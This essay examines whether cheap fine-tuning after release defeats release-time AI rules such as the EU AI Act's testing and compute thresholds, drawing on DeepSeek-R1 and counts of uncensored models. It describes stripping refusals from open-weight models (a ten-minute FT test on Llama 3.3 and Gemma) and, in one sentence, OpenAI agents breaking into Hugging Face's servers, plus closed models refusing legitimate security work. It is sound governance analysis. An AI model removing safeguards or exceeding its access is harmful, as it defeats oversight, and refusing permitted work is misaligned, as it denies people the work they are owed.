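# Does cheap modification after release make AI model rules ineffective?

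## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) partly through rules on models, the trained programs at the core of chatbots and image generators. Release-time rules apply before or when a model goes on the market, and may require its developer to test it, document it or check it against a legal threshold. A common objection is that anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it for very little money after the original developer has met every legal duty. If the retrained copies cause the harm, the developer's tests were done on a model that the people doing the harm no longer use.

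### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine what it produces for a given input. To train a model, a developer starts with random weights, feeds the model a very large body of text or images, and uses software to adjust the weights after each batch so that the model's predictions improve slightly. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

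Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta with its Llama series, let anyone download the model's weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own or a partner's servers and sell access to the output. The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months.

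Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than the original training used. It produces a derivative, a complete model with its own file of weights, which its maker can publish as the original developer did. Most fine-tuning is harmless and much of it is useful. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of minority languages. A central developer is unlikely to make a separate version for each of several hundred languages, but speakers of those languages can adapt a downloaded model themselves.

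Why this costs so little is a matter of arithmetic. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and they estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Fine-tuning keeps the number of weights the same but uses fewer tokens than the original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculated the compute used for Orca, a model with 13 billion weights. The original training covered about a trillion tokens and used roughly 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning covered about 24 billion tokens and used roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 2.5 percent of the original compute. Across the techniques they surveyed, fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training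 compute and sometimes less than 0.01 percent, though one mathematics model needed about 10 percent. They cite an estimate that the compute for GPT-4 cost around $50 million, of which 1 percent is $500,000 and 0.01 percent is $5,000. These figures date from 2023 and exclude labour, which can cost more than the compute. One improvement in mathematics used almost no compute but required 800,000 human judgements of reasoning steps.

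Refusals are even cheaper to change, because developers usually add them late and with little training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that when OpenAI first taught GPT-3 to follow instructions and human preferences, the extra training took about 0.3 percent of the compute used for the original training. Developers use the same kind of training to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a small amount of further training can undo it. According to the literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute.

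### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains an example of each main type of release-time duty. The duties fall on the "provider" who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, usually the original developer. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether by download or through a paid service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers had to comply from 2 August 2025 and that the Commission enforces compliance, including with fines, from 2 August 2026.

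Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Incident reporting continues after release, so even this article is only partly a release-time rule.

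The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets out which models carry systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if the total compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and states that thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and risk. The presumption therefore depends on how well compute predicts capability.

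The third duty is documentation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, providers must write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date. They must also give a version of it to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models need not supply the technical documentation or the version for those companies unless the model carries systemic risk.

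### The premises

Set out in steps, the objection to such duties looks like this:

1. The duty attaches to one set of weights, the set that the original developer releases.
2. Other people can cheaply change the property that the duty concerns, for instance the model's refusal to help with a weapon.
3. The people who make the change (the modifiers) fall outside the rule, or regulators cannot reach them.
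4. The harm that legislators want to prevent comes from the changed copies.
5. So the duty does not reduce that harm.

Premise 3 covers two different situations. In the first, legislators have left modifiers out on purpose and can revise that choice. The EU has mostly done this, treating modifiers as providers only when they use more than a third of the original training compute. In the second, the modifier is anonymous or part of a scattered group, so revising the law changes little. Chan and colleagues expected regulators to struggle to impose the cost of expert testing on these developers, and thought that even a dedicated testing body might not keep up with the number of models.

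The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. If a share *s* of the expected harm comes from changed copies, and the duty cuts the harm from unchanged copies by a fraction *r*, then the duty cuts total expected harm by a fraction *r*(1 − *s*), even if it has no effect on changed copies. With *s* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.5 (invented numbers), the reduction is 15 percent. The reduction is close to zero only if nearly all the harm comes from changed copies or the duty has almost no effect even on unchanged ones.

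A second gap is that the premises cover what happens to a model after release but not the decision to release it. Test results can affect that decision. If a developer finds in evaluation that a model is dangerous and keeps it closed, nobody outside has the weights to retrain.

The strong version of the objection is that release-time rules achieve nothing, and the weak version is that they achieve something, but not enough without further measures. The evidence on cost directly supports the weak version. The strong version also requires that *s* be close to 1 and that developers release their models regardless of test results. Davidson and colleagues took the weak position early on. They pointed out that regulators who watch for very large training runs would miss cheap later improvements, and concluded that governance should also cover those improvements and deployment. They did not suggest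 dropping the rules on training.

### Williams, Schuett and Anderljung on modifiers

The fullest policy treatment is *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. It says that modification "can make rules on upstream developers ineffective". Upstream developers are the original developers. Downstream developers are those who modify someone else's model or build software around it without touching its weights. The paper claims only that this can happen, and it recommends more duties for original developers.

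Williams and colleagues describe modifiers as a large and mixed group. Hugging Face, a site where people store and share models, reportedly held over 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of earlier ones. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's closed models grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 within 2023. Some modifiers mean harm, but others weaken safeguards without knowing it, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can have that effect. Williams and colleagues say that verifiable cases of modifiers causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because harm is difficult to trace to a modification and because journalists report on misuse without asking whether anyone had altered the model. They may well be right, but premise 4 still rests more on plausibility than on documented cases.

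One of the three policies considered is for legislators to put duties directly on modifiers, such as registering with an authority or testing the changed model. Regulators could then act against the person who made the dangerous change, but they would have thousands more people to supervise, many of them in small firms that cannot afford compliance. A modifier also may not understand someone else's model well enough to find its risks.

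Alternatively, legislators could require original developers to plan for modification. Williams and colleagues list testing modified versions, vetting customers before they may fine-tune, monitoring fine-tuning for forbidden data, and limiting its size, for example to 10 percent of the original training compute. They also list "buffers", which are protections put in place at a capability level below the dangerous one, to leave room for later improvement. One drawback is that regulators might have no power over the modifier. Another is that developers might respond by forbidding modification altogether or by watching customers too closely. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

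The remaining policy is to pass no new regulation, clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers, and publish voluntary guidance. Courts can handle risks that legislators did not foresee, and they act only on harm that has happened. But the injured party would have to prove carelessness and causation with little access to the facts, and liability law develops slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance in any case, duties on original developers once governments regulate models at all, and targeted duties on modifiers if harm from modified models continues. They would regulate original developers first because these developers have the resources, several already take some of these precautions voluntarily, and the law would cover fewer people. The later rule they sketch for modifiers would apply only to someone who changes an already regulated model and either knowingly alters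 its safeguards significantly or has other reason to think the risk has become unacceptable. That person would have to register and show that the risk is under control.

Their preferred policy is weakest for open-weight models, which are the easiest to change. They concede that many of the duties it places on original developers are impractical for these models. A developer cannot vet the people who download a public file or monitor how they use it. The remaining duties are mostly work before release: testing modified versions, leaving a buffer, and writing warnings and licence terms.

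### Refusals, capabilities and paperwork

Premise 2 refers to "the property that the duty concerns", which is different for each of the three EU duties. The premise is best supported for refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen training examples. The same paper opposes restrictions on open weights on the ground that customers can also fine-tune many closed models and weaken them in the same way. That is correct, but the two cases are not equal. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that it is irreversible, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw the altered version.

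Capabilities are harder to judge. Davidson and colleagues measured improvements by their "compute-equivalent gain", which is *C′*/*C* if a model trained with compute *C* performs, after the improvement, as well as an unimproved model trained with *C′*. Most of the improvements they studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU threshold of 10^25. If fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original compute produces a gain of 5, the model performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the task in question, but its total compute rises only to 4.04 × 10^24.

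This is a real problem for compute thresholds, but the reported gains may be overstated, because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, whose benchmarks may favour the technique. Most gains were also confined to a narrow field. Several of the improvements came from better prompts or surrounding software and didn't change the weights, so keeping a model closed would not rule them out. In capability tests, a finding that a model can do something dangerous also applies to its copies unless someone removes the ability, but a finding that it *cannot* may stop being true after the next round of fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues would therefore treat any measured capability as a lower bound.

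The premise hardly applies to documentation requirements. Fine-tuning can't make a summary of the original training data false, but the summary won't fully describe the modified model. This is a nuisance for a company building on that model, though much less serious than a missing safeguard.

### Replies

Defenders of release-time rules have several answers, and experiments and events between 2023 and 2026 bear on each of them:

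- Many users will never alter a model, because they lack the skill or the incentive, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.
- Developers can retrain a copy for harmful purposes themselves and decide on release by the result, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.
- Developers can build models that are expensive to alter, an aim that researchers have so far found hard to achieve, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).
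- Developers can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that there is less for a modifier to recover.
- A developer who keeps the weights can correct or withdraw a model after release.
- Legislators can count modified models under the same thresholds and make large modifiers responsible for them.
- Rules on hosts, applications and users apply whichever model someone used and whoever altered it.
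- Governments learn from tests what a model can do, even where no safeguard will last.

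## Altered copies of Llama, Gemma and other open-weight models

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* published a test of how easily refusals can be removed from well-known open-weight models. Its journalists worked with Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, and used a tool that anyone can download. According to The Irish Times' reprint, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), they removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

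For refusals, this supports premise 2 about as directly as a test can. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the FT reported that the models responded but not whether their answers were correct or better than a search engine's results. The abuse stories are an exception because the text itself is the harm.

The tool's author told the FT that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a later Google model, within 90 minutes of its release. This is his own claim, but it is believable given that the FT altered Llama in ten minutes. If he is right, regulators have almost no time between a model's release and the appearance of altered copies.

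### Counting the copies

Journalists most often quote a figure from NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), which reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Later that year, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported that a search for the same technique returned more than 8,000 results. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which users had downloaded 13 million times.

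Researchers have also collected the listings themselves. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for text models with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" in their names, tags or descriptions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with about 1,200 models known to lack safeguards and used software to infer which related models also lacked them. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, used a language model to sort 17,727 search results into original alterations, repackaged copies and false hits. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted new models by month.

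| Who counted | What they counted on Hugging Face | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Models listed under one technique | May 2026 | Over 6,000 (about 600 in 2024) |
| CBS News | Search results for the same technique | Later in 2026 | Over 8,000 |
| The tool's author | Models made with his tool | Up to May 2026 | Over 3,500, with 13 million downloads |
| Sokhansanj | Text-model repositories found by keyword | Up to September 2025 | 8,608, with 43.1 million downloads |
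| Lin and colleagues | Text models without safeguards, including some that never had any | Up to about March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Altered models and repackaged copies | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| ThreatDown | New models without safeguards per month | July 2025 to April 2026 | From 75 to 822 |

These numbers can't be added together or read as one series. Repackaged copies explain much of the difference between them. Volunteers compress an altered model so that it runs on an ordinary computer, then upload the result under their own accounts. 10a Labs' data show an average of 2.4 such copies per altered model. The same data allow a rough check of the tool author's claim of 3,500 models by May. Modifiers published about 89 altered models a month before his tool appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. His tool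 accounts for a little over half of the later ones, or roughly 800 by early March 2026. His total is therefore plausible only if it includes repackaged copies or if growth was very fast in the spring.

The copies are also hard to withdraw. Three accounts made 52 percent of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, but copies of its files survive elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied were also on at least one of five other hosting sites.

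Download figures need even more care. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so someone who runs a model on a new cloud machine each day may be counted each time. All 8,608 repositories together had 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Many of the downloads in Lin and colleagues' data are of unmodified models. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million. Some 73 million of these, or 40 percent, are of seven models that their original developers, Mistral AI and EleutherAI, released with few or no safeguards. A user may well do harm with one of these models, but nobody had to undo a developer's work first. The objection to release-time rules concerns modified models, so these downloads should not count as evidence for it.

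### Evidence of harm

In early 2025, Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of a modified model causing harm. There is more evidence now, though most of it is about products and intentions.

In the most detailed study, Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI applications and found 188 websites that seemed to offer text without restrictions. They identified models behind 65 of them, and 52 used at least one open-weight model without safeguards. Of those 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Nearly half used a model commercially although its licence forbade it.

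One of the sites, Muah.AI, comes closest to a documented case of harm. This erotic role-play service, with over 14,000 active users, had reportedly offered role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The company has rules against such prompts and had begun to remove them, but users found ways around the rules. Lin and colleagues worked out from user discussions that the company had renamed two open-weight models, apparently to hide their origin. Both had been altered to answer everything. Even in this case, it is difficult to attribute the harm to the altered models, because paying customers could also choose closed models such as GPT-4.

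Studies of applications built on altered models and shared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, give different estimates of how many are malicious. 10a Labs classed 25 percent of its sample of 1,643 as malicious. Two security professionals who read through 229 applications for Lin and colleagues classed 14, or 6 percent, as malicious. The lower figure seems safer to rely on, though the definitions differ, because 10a Labs used a language model's judgements without checking them against a human's. Most of these applications seem to have few users. The 1,643 in the 10a Labs sample had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or an average of seven each.

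Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. Some of these advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that its sellers claimed ran on EleutherAI's GPT-J. GPT-J was released before developers routinely trained models to refuse harmful requests, so WormGPT's makers had no refusals to remove.

NPR describes its evidence as anecdotal. A person in a chat room sympathetic to Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the tool that the FT had tested to a user who wanted help with scam calls. In April 2026 NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, showed altered models to members of Congress, but this was a demonstration. SentinelLABS's *Silent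 Brothers* reported 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models, which no developer can monitor, but it did not establish how many of the models were altered or what people did with them.

All of this is evidence that people want altered text models, sometimes for crimes, but none of it links a model to a completed attack or stolen money. There is more evidence on image models, which Sokhansanj left out of the count partly because people already routinely alter them and run them at home.

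Few cases of harm from altered open-weight models are likely to be recorded, even if the harm is real. A company that runs a closed model can see what its customers type. CBS News reports that Anthropic found accounts using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported them. Nobody can monitor a model on a private laptop this way, so an investigator would learn of its role only by seizing the machine or getting a confession. Known cases will therefore overrepresent misuse of closed models.

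Even so, the known cases count against the strong version of the objection. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence and to make fake images of child abuse. No one has shown that *s*, the share of expected harm from altered copies, is close to 1. People with bad intentions probably choose altered copies more often than other users do, so *s* may be well above the altered copies' share of downloads. The sources do not include an estimate of *s*, and I would not offer one.

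Altered models also have legitimate users. Police can use them to simulate an attacker's planning, and security researchers need answers that more restricted models refuse to give. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate, because the leading closed models misclassified their requests as an attempted attack and refused them. ThreatDown states that the safeguard-free models it had counted did not cause that break-in.

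### Licences and model cards after the first copy

If an altered copy can't be recalled, the next best option might be to tell its users what it is. On Hugging Face, that information is in the licence and the model card, which is the developer's description of the model's training, intended uses, test results and risks. Both are voluntary for most uploaders. Whether altered copies keep them matters for any rule that relies on documentation.

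Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied this in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, using all 1.86 million models on the site at the time. They downloaded every model's card and metadata, the short structured entries for things like licence, language and task. One entry names the model the uploader started from, and they used these entries to draw family trees linking parent models to their derivatives.

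The licence differed between parent and derivative models in 14.98 percent of 320,065 pairs. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that changes would mostly run from earlier licences to later ones, and 84 percent of all changes fit that order. Google's Gemma licence comes first, followed by several Llama licences, and most of the licences at the end carry few conditions on use.

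Google's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative of Gemma to include the agreement, and they forbid uses such as sexual chatbots. But when the licence of a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences with no such clauses. The original terms may still bind the modifier, and the new licence may breach them, but a person who downloads the derivative in good faith will not find the original terms on its page.

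Derivatives also have shorter model cards than their parents. Where both models have a card, the parent's is on average about twice as long, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derivatives' cards contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which usually means the fine-tuning software filled in a template.

These measures cover length and wording, and Laufer and colleagues did not check whether the passages on risk had been dropped. A short card may link to the parent model's card. The family trees rely on what uploaders declare, so they omit models whose origin the uploader conceals. The great majority of derivatives in the data were not made to remove refusals, and I expect people who remove refusals to document their models less than average. Lin and colleagues built their detection software because the descriptions of such models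 were often incomplete.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, reports that only about 7 percent go to models that people have modified at least twice in succession. Licences with acceptable-use policies are also gaining share there from unrestricted ones. This is compatible with what Laufer and colleagues found, because original developers may be adding conditions to their popular new models while the people who modify those models drop the conditions.

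### What the original card still tells a user

If a derivative did come with its parent's full model card, some of the card would still be accurate. If a modifier has only removed the model's refusals, the description of the original training data still holds, and the figure for training compute becomes a minimum. The number of weights is the same, but a repackager may have stored each one less precisely to save memory, which can reduce the model's accuracy somewhat.

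Test scores for general ability probably remain a fair guide after a model is altered. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five originals. About 3 percent of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, compared with none of the originals'. Sokhansanj concludes that a model can be made compliant without losing ability. That may go a little too far, because counting broken answers doesn't measure skill, and CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) warns that removing refusals often degrades the largest models. Neither source gives reason to think that it makes a model more able.

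The refusal rate on a model's card does not apply to an altered copy. In Sokhansanj's test, the original models complied with 19.2 percent of unsafe requests and the altered models with 80.0 percent, and model size made no consistent difference. Lin and colleagues tested other models with other requests and measured compliance rates of 23 percent for models with safeguards and 69 percent for those without. The copy also lacks any filter that the original developer ran around the model, because the filter was never part of the weights.

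Less obviously, modification can also make a model card's statements about temperament inaccurate. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft paper named after one technique for removing refusals, compares a Gemma and a Qwen model with altered copies made by the same modifier. The models had to bet on whether something would go up or down, a task unrelated to refusals. The altered Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. The altered Gemma also expressed less confidence than the original, while the altered Qwen expressed more. Two models and one task are a narrow basis, but if the result holds, readers can't correct the original model card by a fixed amount. A company that chose the original for its caution would have to test the copy separately.

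### Testing refusals and testing capability

Google and Meta both know that people alter their models. Google told the FT that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its own models undergo rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any version it thinks poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. The strength of these answers depends on what the evaluations measure.

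An article in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, describes a benchmark that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism built to measure how much models help someone preparing an attack. The article distinguishes a model's capability, which sets the upper limit on the help it could give, from its safeguards, which determine how much of that help it actually gives. In the benchmark's pilot, almost one-third of responses gave meaningful help even with the safeguards in place.

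A hypothetical example shows why a model's refusals and its knowledge need separate tests. Evaluators ask a model 100 technical questions about a weapon. It refuses 90 and answers 10, 8 of them correctly. The evaluators could report that the model refuses 90 percent of dangerous questions, or that it gave only 8 correct answers out of 100. Both are true of the original model, but a regulator would learn very little from them about a copy that never refuses. If the evaluators first remove the refusals themselves and ask again, they may find that the model gets 80 answers right, or 12. That result measures the knowledge in the weights, and it applies to every copy from which someone later removes the refusals in the same way.

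The ten-minute alteration removes a model's refusals, so a rule requiring developers to show before release that a model refuses dangerous requests protects only the people who use the original. The alteration matters much less if the rule requires developers to measure what the model can do without its refusals. Those results are still useful after release, and developers get them while they can still decide to keep the weights private. OpenAI ran a demanding version of this test on its open-weight gpt-oss models before publishing them.

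This also means that a developer can't treat trained refusals as a mitigation for an open-weight release, though they would be a reasonable part of the defence for a closed model. If Meta found that a model had dangerous capabilities and counted its refusals among the "sufficient mitigations", the FT's experiment suggests that anyone with the right tool could remove them. I think this is the most practical lesson of the case, and legislators could add it to a testing duty in one sentence.

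Such a duty would have to cover small models, because those are the ones people mostly alter. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion weights. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly a fourteenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25, so Article 55 doesn't require the model to be evaluated unless the Commission designates it individually. Modification therefore didn't undo the EU's testing duty for most of the copies that journalists and researchers have counted, because the duty never applied to the original models.

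Capability tests also do little to prevent the harms that appear most often in the evidence. Almost any text model can write a sexual story or a plausible scam message, so a developer would learn nothing from testing for that ability and would be unlikely to withhold a model because of it. Refusals are the only protection within the model against such uses, and people who modify the model remove them. The remaining protection is the law that applies to those who run or use the services, and a subscription site like Muah.AI is at least easier to find than whoever altered the model behind it.

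For weapons and serious hacking, where models do vary in ability, the test depends on how well the evaluators remove the model's refusals. If they damage the model in the process, they will underestimate what a more skilful modifier could get out of it. The result also does not hold for a modifier who adds abilities to the model as well as removing its refusals.

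## DeepSeek-R1: a large capability gain from a little further training

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model for mathematics, programming and other problems that take many steps to solve. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3, a general model it had released about a month earlier. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on a hard mathematics test. The further training cost about 5 percent as much as V3's, and the total compute remained well below the EU's threshold.

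### The compute behind V3 and R1

V3 has 671 billion weights, but only some of them process any given token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the number of active weights at 37 billion per token, and only those count towards the arithmetic. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

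This is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10^25 and place V3 far above the threshold. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches 2.9 × 10^24 with a more detailed formula, so the estimate of about a third seems sound.

DeepSeek reports the compute for R1's further training only in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour). The training took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.664 million for V3's main training run. If the chips did as much arithmetic per hour in both cases, the R1 stage added about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and brought the total to about 3.5 × 10^24. DeepSeek could have repeated the stage 37 times before reaching 10^25 FLOP. A different company doing the same work would also have used far less than one-third of the original compute, the threshold at which the EU treats a modifier as a provider.

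### What R1 gained

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by training the V3 base model on problems with answers that software could check, such as mathematics and programming, and rewarding correct answers in the right format. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions at this stage. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek rewrote some of them as cleaner examples and used these to start training R1.

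| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, percent solved | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems, percent solved | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, percent of human entrants beaten | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions, percent correct | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software, percent fixed | 42.0 | 49.2 |
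| MMLU | General knowledge, percent correct | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions on format, percent correct | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The gains are largest in mathematics and contest programming, where software can check an answer quickly. Repairs to real software take much longer to check, which DeepSeek says is why it did little reinforcement learning on them and saw little improvement.

DeepSeek filtered test questions out of the training data but concedes that its filter can't catch paraphrases, so some may have remained. The AIME 2025 results are better evidence because the competition took place after the training. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average and V3 solved 3.3, while human entrants averaged 6.2. Students qualify for the US Mathematical Olympiad through an index that combines this score with one from an earlier contest. V3 scored 131.3 on the index and R1 scored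 256.7, and DeepSeek used a qualifying cut-off of 251.5. The further training would have taken the model past a capability threshold set at that cut-off, while raising total compute by about 5 percent.

DeepSeek's published tests capped V3's answers at 8,192 tokens, while R1 could use up to 32,768, so V3's mathematics scores may be somewhat low and the gap between the models overstated. But DeepSeek had trained the finished V3 on answers from an early internal version of R1, so V3 already had some of the improvement.

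R1 also needs more computation each time someone uses it. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7 percent. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the difference, because taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. A threshold for training compute doesn't count the computation needed to use a model.

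R1 also gave unsafe responses more often than V3. In DeepSeek's own safety tests without a filter, 17.6 percent of V3's responses and 25.2 percent of R1's were unsafe. When the testers added prompts designed to get around refusals, the rates rose to 36.4 percent for V3 and 85.9 percent for R1. With DeepSeek's filter in place, R1's rate under the same prompts was 4.3 percent, but people who download the weights don't get the filter. Within weeks, a regulator with only V3's safety results would have badly underestimated how often R1 could respond unsafely.

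### What the cost figures leave out

DeepSeek puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. This figure excludes wages and earlier research and trial runs on the model's design and data, and it doesn't reflect what DeepSeek paid for its chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) says some people doubt DeepSeek's training numbers. The GPU hours at least look plausible, since the formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts about 2.5 million.

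The $294,000 figure for R1 came out later, with the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature* in September 2025. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* describes it as the company's first estimate of R1's training cost. It covers $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The figure also excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model and pay for researchers and for the people who rewrote and checked examples.

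Dividing $294,000 by $5.576 million gives 5.3 percent. Further training's share of DeepSeek's full spending could be higher or lower, because nobody outside the company knows how much research went into each stage. The 5.3 percent figure is still quite informative for the argument about modification, because DeepSeek published both the method and the weights, so a later team would not have to pay for the base model or repeat all the research. That team would still need people who could make the method work, and would probably have several failed runs.

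### Compute-equivalent gain

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues measured earlier improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute would have produced the same benefit. In one example, researchers fine-tuned a model to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the model rated highest. With this method, a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion weights outperformed a version with 175 billion weights that didn't use it. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Fine-tuning used about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but each answer took around 200 times as much compute to produce.

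The R1 stage cost about 5 percent as much as V3, which is high compared with the survey, where fine-tuning typically cost under 1 percent of the original training.

Compute-equivalent gain is unreliable when extra compute hardly improves scores on a test, because even a modest improvement from another source then translates into an enormous gain. For one mathematics model, a fitted curve produced a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of these fitted estimates implausibly high. Comparisons between different families of models are also unreliable. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours to train the largest Llama 3.1, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and on better chips. R1 easily beats that Llama model in mathematics, but this doesn't establish a gain of more than 11, because V3 beats it too, by 39.2 to 23.3 percent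 on AIME 2024, so DeepSeek's design and data account for part of the difference.

V3's result is a problem for compute thresholds whether or not anyone modifies models after release. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes the result as a sign that models could keep improving even if the supply of compute stopped growing. A regulator who uses training compute to estimate a model's ability would therefore have to revise the threshold as training methods improve.

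Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several techniques for the same task would bring diminishing returns, though they had too little data to test this. DeepSeek's results fit that expectation in mathematics. R1-Zero had already reached 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, and all the later stages brought R1 only to 79.8. Those stages improved other scores much more, such as the one for following instructions on format, which rose from 46.6 to 83.3 percent.

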